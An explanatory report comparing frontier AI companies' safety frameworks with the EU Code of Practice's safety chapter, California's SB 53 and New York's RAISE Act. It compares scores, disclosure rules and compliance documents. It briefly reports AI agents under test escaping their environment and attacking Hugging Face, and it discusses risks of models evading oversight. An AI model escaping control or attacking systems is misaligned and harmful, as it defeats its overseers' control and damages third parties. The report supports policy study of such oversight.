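# How frontier AI companies' safety frameworks compare with the EU Code's safety and security chapter

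## Company safety frameworks and the three laws that now apply to them

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company assesses and limits the most severe risks of its most capable models. These risks could kill many people or cause disastrous damage. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. Under most frameworks, the company picks a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for it, and sets in advance a level, or risk tier, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. When a model reaches that tier, the company must put the safeguards in place before releasing it and, under some frameworks, before training it further.

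For about two years, companies' safety frameworks were purely voluntary policies. Three laws now apply to them. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. In response, some companies have written a separate compliance framework to meet their legal duties, which they keep alongside the voluntary policy.

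### Origins, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and set safeguards for each level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in several categories of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels", in May 2024.

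Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. No authority could enforce these promises, so a company that missed the deadline, or set its thresholds so loosely that no model could cross them, risked only its reputation. Still, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. OpenAI and Google revised theirs during 2025.

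Lawmakers built on the companies' existing frameworks. In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature credits the major developers with voluntarily making frameworks an industry best practice, but says that not all of them give the public consistent and sufficient information. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also draws on company practice. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what is accepted as such among the providers of the most advanced models. Companies and lawmakers have therefore influenced each other, and where a company's document resembles the Code, the resemblance may predate the Code.

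### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act binds every company that puts a covered model on the EU market. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, explains in its comparison of the laws. The Act applies regardless of a company's revenue, although the Code allows small and medium-sized firms simpler ways to comply.

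The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. In a statement accompanying the final text, they warned that the compute threshold might soon stop distinguishing the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

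The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

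The Code is a separate instrument, which the Commission published in July 2025 after nine months of drafting. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to frontier models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. Under Article 55, a company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and it warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information.

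Under the Act, only compliance with a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of conformity, so signing the Code does not. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, and a departure from the Code is not automatically a breach. A signatory that ignores part of the chapter loses its most convenient proof of compliance and has to show compliance another way.

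The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included most of the large Western developers:

- Signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Fastweb, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer and a number of smaller firms.
- Signed only the safety and security chapter: xAI, which must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.
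- Refused: Meta, which argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not appear on the list either. The chapter applies to fewer companies than the length of the list suggests, because many of the smaller signatories do not train models anywhere near the threshold and have no obligations under the chapter until they do.

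The chapter consists of ten commitments, each of which the European Commission's text breaks down into more specific "measures". In plain words, a signatory undertakes to:

1. Write a Safety and Security Framework, follow it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the systemic risks that each model could pose, by a structured process.
3. Analyse each of those risks, through tests of the model, research and monitoring after release.
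4. Decide by stated criteria whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are.
5. Build safeguards into the model and the way people get access to it, robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to get round them.
6. Protect the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market.
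8. Assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the company, with the staff, money and computing power to match.
9. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries of the framework and the Model Reports where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

The fourth commitment is the strongest on paper because it covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. Its strength in a given case depends on criteria that the company writes itself. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but the chapter sets no thresholds of its own.

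### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Only large frontier developers, which also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, must have a framework. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations can therefore face all the European duties and none of the Californian ones.

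SB 53 requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to one million dollars per violation, including for a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. METR describes the framework's commitments as legally binding. The law also requires a public report with each new model, regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from the developer's internal use of its models, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

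New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law, but took longer to get there. The legislature passed a first version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one. Much of the new text, including the definition of the models covered, came from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment dropped an earlier test based on training costs of more than $100 million. MultiState notes that it also removed the third-party audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.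 Commentary from 2025 often describes the original version, which will never take effect.

The final RAISE Act uses California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in revenue. The operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the revenue includes that of affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid the law by placing its models in a small subsidiary. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The attorney general can seek up to one million dollars for a first violation and up to three million for each later one, but private parties cannot sue under the law.

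New York also creates a supervisor, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive incident reports, collect disclosure statements from large developers and charge those developers for its running costs. A developer that fails to file its statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office's power to make rules matters more in the long run. The New York State Senate's text expressly allows it to consider further publication duties and to have developers send it their frameworks. California splits the work between the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports, and the attorney general, who brings cases.

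European penalties are orders of magnitude larger than American ones. For a company with a turnover of ten billion euros, the maximum European penalty is 300 million euros, compared with one to three million dollars for a single violation in the two states. But the American laws are more direct, because a state attorney general can act on a broken promise in a framework without first showing that the company breached a broader duty to control risk.

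Illinois has passed a fourth, similar law, SB 315. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and annual independent audits do not begin until 2028. No other state requires such audits.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, though opponents of state regulation had tried several routes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. A White House legislative framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal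 law already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

The Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act, which covers a different subject, and Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled. In November 2026 the department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the earlier task force's work and coordinates the department's civil litigation in the field, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department could still sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

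Congress is the more likely source of change. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the areas that the state laws cover. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the midterm elections have given Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. There was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December, when Keith (2026) covered a debate on the question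 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The RAISE Act was also still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), checked on 10 November.

### What a framework must contain, and who may read it

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same ten subjects. The difference lies in the opening words of the list: California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, New York to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each. A company could satisfy California with a statement of method and find New York's new office asking for specifics. The Code's list is shorter and cut differently. Set side by side, the requirements are these:

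| Subject | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| General content | High-level description of all present and planned measures against systemic risk | Protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk |
| Outside standards | No separate item, but the framework must be "state-of-the-art" | How the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice |
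| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers, with reasons for them and for how the company uses them | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in several tiers if the developer wishes |
| Safeguards | What the company would need to put in place at each tier | How the developer applies mitigations in light of its assessments |
| Forecasts | Estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | None |
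| Tests during development | The points at which the company will run lighter tests, with reasons | None |
| Decision to go ahead | Criteria for an acceptable risk; whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision | Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| Outside assessment | Under the general description | How the developer uses third parties |
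| Security | Under the general description | How the developer protects unreleased model weights |
| Incidents | Under the general description | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| Responsibility | Who answers for which part of the process | Internal governance that ensures the developer carries out its protocols |
| Internal use | No separate item, but the general description takes in models that the company itself uses | How the developer manages risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight |
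| Updates | How the company updates and approves the framework; assessment at least every 12 months; a changelog | What triggers an update; yearly review; publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Who receives the text | The AI Office gets all of it; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public gets the text, with redactions |

"Model weights" are the numerical parameters that training produces; whoever holds a copy can run the model.

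The three laws overlap enough that a company could cover them all in one document. Most of what the Code adds is explanation of why the company set its tiers where it did, why a risk below them is acceptable, and when it expects to reach the next one. The American state laws explicitly list more operational subjects, most clearly internal use. A company working only from the Code's list of contents could cover internal use in a sentence or two, but the state laws require a separate passage on it.

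The rules on disclosure differ more. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It must publish only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Under the state laws, the developer must publish the framework itself and may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The RAISE Act also requires the developer to describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

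The full text that a company files with the AI Office may contain forecasts, criteria and justifications that the company does not publish. If a published framework lacks an element of the Code, the company may have left it out entirely or given it only to the AI Office. A published framework can therefore show that a company adopted something from the Code, but it is much weaker evidence that the company did not.

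### Wording, written commitment and practice

When a company revises its framework after a new law, three different things may have changed, and they are easy to run together.

Wording is the document's vocabulary and layout. If a company renames its "capability thresholds" to "systemic risk tiers" without changing the definitions, a regulator will find the text easier to check against the Code, but the company has promised nothing new. A written commitment is a statement that the company will do something, under conditions that a reader could later verify. If the same company adds a dated forecast of when its models will reach the next tier, it has taken on a commitment, because it must now produce the forecast and defend it. Practice is what actually happens inside the company, including which tests staff run, which releases they delay, and who can block a decision.

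The three can change independently. A company can adopt the Code's terms while loosening its promises, or write down for the first time something it has done for years. The state laws may encourage companies to loosen their promises. When a company can be fined a million dollars for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will", and its framework may promise less than one it wrote voluntarily. It therefore matters a good deal which of its documents a company designates as its framework under the law.

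Anyone can establish a framework's wording and written commitments by reading its successive versions, but what a company does in practice is harder to see. Evidence of that comes from reports on individual models, incidents, outside evaluators and, increasingly, litigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out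 over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provision, not SB 53. A company can therefore be sued over its practices under laws other than the three framework statutes, and a framework that satisfied all three would not necessarily have prevented the suit against OpenAI.

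## How much of the Code was already company practice in 2025

Only company documents that the Code's drafting could not have influenced can show which similarities are older than the Code. The large developers took part in the drafting, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May, both appeared while it was under way, so even they may reflect the Code's drafts.

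August 2024 is a cleaner starting point because it predates the drafting of the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) first appeared that month, and the policies it covered then already set capability thresholds, committed companies to testing their models against them, and tied stronger security and safeguards to the results. They also set conditions for halting development and release. The core of the Code's third to sixth commitments, on analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and guarding against misuse and theft, therefore had a precedent in company policy.

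### What most frameworks shared

METR's December 2025 edition covers the twelve frameworks companies had published by then and quotes the Code and SB 53 alongside them. It counts how many frameworks contain each of nine elements. The last column here pairs each element with the Code commitment closest in subject.

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) | Missing from | Commitment in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
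| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – | 5 |
| Accountability | 12 | – | 8 |
| Policy for updates | 12 | – | 1 |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver | 6 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 4 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA | 4 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI | 1 and 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI | 4 |
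| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | 3 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 (an Emirati company) and Microsoft had all nine. Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, had published no framework, despite promising one in Seoul.

Some of the wording is also similar. Microsoft's framework, which dates from around the Paris summit, rates a model "critical" if it "significantly lowers the barriers" to a low-skilled actor using a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Code's description of the same risk includes the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Microsoft had used its wording months before the final Code appeared. The names for thresholds, however, differed from company to company. Google had "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic "Capability Thresholds" and OpenAI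 "High" and "Critical" capability, while the Code has "systemic risk tiers".

METR's counts show whether an element is present, and the standard for counting it can be low. For accountability, a stated intention to set up some form of oversight is enough. Measuring how much the companies had promised requires a source that grades the text.

### How detailed the promises were

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, graded the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its researchers drew 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.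 Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

The study notes that its criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions but leaves a proper mapping to future work. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria within days of the Code's publication, so SaferAI can hardly have fitted the criteria to the final text. A score is therefore a rough guide to how far a framework had developed the kind of content the Code calls for, not a measure of compliance.

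| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
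| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

Small differences in score mean little, because the scoring involves judgement and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. But Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scored level with Google, which signed it. The companies that signed were not consistently the ones whose frameworks most resembled the Code in 2025.

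The study also calculates that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion, compared with a median of 18 percent. On governance, this "peer ceiling" is 75 percent against a median of 20. Companies could therefore have copied good governance provisions from their peers, but these were scattered across several companies. OpenAI had a safety advisory group, G42 a management committee for AI risk, and Microsoft named senior executives responsible for particular risks. On analysing and evaluating risks, the ceiling is only 39 percent, so a company trying to meet the Code's demands would often have had no peer to copy.

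### What few or no frameworks contained

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, made the most direct comparison. Its tables from late 2025 compare the then-current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's individual measures. It found no published framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The tables do not score the frameworks, and some entries are generous. For example, Google's column is headed with version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, but its entries for decision-making and oversight list three councils named in version 2.0. The institute labels these as coming from the older version, but version 3.0 had replaced the names with an unspecified "appropriate governance function".

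The tables and SaferAI's scores show little precedent for the Code's requirement of open-ended testing, which is meant to reveal model behaviour that nobody predicted. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and bug bounties that could help with this. SaferAI gives nine of the twelve companies zero for identifying unknown risks before release, and none more than 10 percent. SaferAI's reading is closer to the Code, because a bug bounty usually finds new routes to a harm that the company already tracks, and the Code also requires companies to look for harms they do not track.

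The Code also requires a written scenario for each systemic risk, describing who might do what with the model and how harm would follow. Meta, the only large Western developer to reject the Code, had already done most of this. Its framework is the clearest precedent for this part of the Code and lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to each. xAI set out five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon but did not join them into full scenarios. The other companies referred to threat modelling but did not publish their threat models.

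Numerical thresholds were even rarer, and no company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". But METR quotes xAI's rule that a model may be released only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on biology and chemistry, so SaferAI overstates the gap when it finds no measurable threshold for safeguards in any framework.

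On governance, the Code calls for an oversight body, executives responsible for particular risks, a member of management who supports and monitors the process, and an assurance role such as a head of internal audit. No company had all of these in its framework. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

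SaferAI's founder reached a similar view of what was new. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code was published, Campos (2025) went through the chapter commitment by commitment. He thought the rules on accepting risks mostly generalised what companies already did, except for the requirement that tiers be measurable. He thought the largest change was the allocation of responsibility inside the company. He also singled out incident reporting, which companies did very little of, and risk estimates, even rough ones such as a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone would misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. He said some laboratories probably made such estimates privately, but none published them because they feared the publicity. His talk and the SaferAI scores are not independent, because he was the lead author of the framework that the scoring criteria come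 from.

All these sources deal mainly with documents, and in 2025 companies sometimes did less than their documents said. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published report on a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before it published the equivalent document, and Campos could not tell whether the company had finished its tests before the release. Conversely, SaferAI concedes that a company with strong internal procedures and a thin public framework would score too low.

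### How company frameworks shaped the laws

All the major technology firms joined the process of drafting the Code "to directly shape the rules", according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Campos counts more than ten workshops between the drafters and model providers. Companies may have had provisions removed as well as added. Mandatory whistleblower protection was in the first three drafts but was dropped from the fourth, and Campos guesses that this was because of pressure from one of the biggest companies. The final text mentions protection from retaliation and reminders of the whistleblower policy only as examples of a healthy risk culture.

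Other similarities come from shared sources. METR and the research institute RAND both took part in drafting the Code. METR had introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, before any company had one, and Google's framework uses RAND's security levels. Campos thinks the Code's security goal amounts to the third of these levels, although the Code does not name it. The Code's sequence of identifying, analysing, accepting and treating risks comes from ordinary risk management, which chemical plants and airlines practised long before AI companies did, so a company's framework may resemble the Code here without either having copied the other.

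The influence of company practice is clearer in the United States, where California's SB 53 makes an existing kind of company document a legal requirement. The law also allows for "multiple-tiered thresholds", a phrase that fairly describes what Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta already used. But lawmakers set some of the terms themselves. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

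### What would count as movement towards the Code

Given this history, a later change is good evidence of the Code's influence only if the company had no earlier version of the same practice, including one it later withdrew. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but the 2025 version did not. If OpenAI restored it, the company would be returning to its own earlier policy as much as following the Code. The same would be true if Google went back to naming its councils.

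Precedents at other companies also weaken the inference that the Code caused a change. A new advisory committee at Anthropic could be an imitation of OpenAI's. The Code also overlaps with SB 53 on thresholds and the security of model weights, so a change in those areas in late 2025 or 2026 could be a response to the Code or to SB 53.

Changes whose only source is the Code are better evidence of its influence. They include terms such as "systemic risk tier" and "Model Report", although these show only that a company has written with the AI Office in mind. A published estimate of the probability of harm would be a new commitment, and so would a forecast of when a model will pass the next tier. A promise merely to "forecast" would not be new, because Anthropic's capability assessments already included forecasting. Harmful manipulation is a good test of the Code's effect on Anthropic, because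 the Code requires every signatory to assess it and version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had expressly left persuasion out as "not yet sufficiently understood".

Companies can also weaken their commitments. SaferAI tracked two frameworks whose new versions came out within three months of the Code, and found that some commitments in both had become vaguer. In August xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September Google removed a benchmark from its threshold for AI-driven research, which gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and replaced it with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) had predicted in July that the Code would probably shift companies towards safer practices, and Campos expected significant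 effects by mid-2026.

Both companies had signed the safety and security chapter, which requires measurable tiers. They may have given the AI Office more exact figures than they published, but on these points their public frameworks were further from the Code in the autumn of 2025 than in the spring.

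## One document or two: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answer several laws

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish both the voluntary safety policy they already had and a separate compliance framework for regulators. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as a companion to its Preparedness Framework. Google has kept to one document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and names none of the three laws.

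The choice has legal consequences, because a company's best-known promises may be in the document that it has not put forward under SB 53.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.3, 26 May 2026) | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) |
| Compliance framework | Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | No separate document |
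| Answer to SB 53 | Compliance framework | Compliance framework | Not stated |
| Answer to the Code | Public documents "including" the compliance framework | A fuller framework, with the compliance framework as its public summary | Not stated |
| Answer to the RAISE Act | Public documents "including" the compliance framework | Not stated | Not stated |

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its compliance framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The document describes how the company assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It also covers risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response, all of which are on California's list of subjects. Anthropic says much of the content came from practices it had followed for years.

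According to the announcement, the framework is for complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic did not name the other requirements, and Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act that same day. Two months later, in a post on its voluntary policy, Anthropic (2026) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code, and said that it addresses their requirements through public documentation that includes the compliance framework. It did not say what else that documentation includes, or whether the AI Office receives this same framework or a longer one.

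In December, the list of risks did not include harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added it to the list on a web page about its voluntary commitments. The addition probably reflects the Code, since Anthropic's voluntary policy had left persuasion out in 2025. Anthropic may have revised the framework between December and July, or its first description may have been incomplete. The page has no version number that would show which happened.

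### OpenAI's compliance framework

OpenAI is more exact about what its document is for. OpenAI designates it as the "Frontier AI Framework" required by SB 53. Under the Code, the same document is the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI therefore has three texts: the voluntary policy, the published compliance framework and the fuller European framework that the published one summarises.

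OpenAI combines European and Californian terms so that one document works in both legal systems. It uses "systemic risk" for both the European concept and SB 53's catastrophic risk, and the document covers any model that meets either law's definition. OpenAI calls its report on each model a "Safety and Security Model Report" and equates it with California's transparency report. The figures for severe harm come from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The chapters largely follow the Code's order, in which OpenAI identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and then turns to safeguards, security and reporting.

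The connection between OpenAI's framework and SB 53 is clearest in the passage on internal use. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model evades the company's oversight. SB 53 requires developers to address that risk.

OpenAI's compliance document relies partly on its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that the documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of that framework for detail on how it governs deployments. A regulator who wants to know how OpenAI approves a release must therefore read the voluntary policy. OpenAI does not say whether this reference makes the appendix part of its legal commitments.

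Many of the promises are weakly worded, which fits the worry that legal liability leads companies to promise less. OpenAI writes that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, that it "may" seek the views of outside experts, and that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments. It is firmer about dates. It will assess the framework at least every 12 months, decide every six months whether the Model Report for its most capable models needs an update, and publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. It also makes one firm promise of substance, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless further safeguards bring the risk down.

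OpenAI published the framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect and does not say in it which document had filled that role since January. The framework also predates the July attack on Hugging Face, so it does not respond to that incident. There is little evidence of later changes. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks companies' policy pages, records edits to the announcement on 9 and 10 September 2026 and rates both as neutral. The second edit removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title. The service tracks the web page, not the PDF that contains the framework, so the framework itself could have been revised without the change appearing in the log.

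### Google's single framework

Google released version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2026, after earlier versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. The update would be easy to miss because Google issued no press release with it, as it had with every earlier version, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy. Google comes closest to mentioning a law in a footnote on other frameworks and guidance, which links to Anthropic's page about SB 53.

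Much of the new text nevertheless resembles the Code. Google now divides its process into five steps, from "risk identification" to a "risk acceptance determination", terms that match the Code's second and fourth commitments. It promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". In a new section on governance, Google says it allocates responsibility for risks "across all levels of the organization", which is the main requirement of the eighth commitment.

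Google does not attribute any of this to a law in its change log, but the GovAI researcher thinks the clearer structure makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. That reading is reasonable because Google signed the whole Code, SB 53 requires a developer of its size to publish a framework, and the company appears to have published no other.

If version 3.1 is Google's framework under SB 53, it covers some of the required topics only briefly. The California law requires a developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Google mentions incidents in passing, mostly as something to learn from, and has no section on how it handles them. The governance section is one paragraph long, and the GovAI researcher objects that Google does not say there who makes which decision or who can block a release.

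Google also made substantive changes in version 3.1. It added risk tiers for "significant" harm, below its existing tiers for "severe" harm, and recommended stronger security for models that could be dangerous if misused. Because Google names no law, outsiders cannot tell whether it made these changes to comply with one or because its staff thought them wise.

### What a public summary leaves out

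OpenAI's published framework lacks several things the Code requires. It has no forecast of when a model will pass the next risk tier. It describes the tiers and gives examples, but gives no reasons for where OpenAI set them. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". Only the AI Office can check whether OpenAI's fuller European framework includes what is missing.

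The same problem affects what OpenAI did include. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Acknowledging such estimates in writing is new, but OpenAI publishes none of the figures, so readers cannot tell whether they are careful calculations or rough labels such as "low".

Companies' public safety documents are generally selective. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a model's capability passes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and "selective disclosure" before it reaches a public document. A company that publishes a summary makes a further selection.

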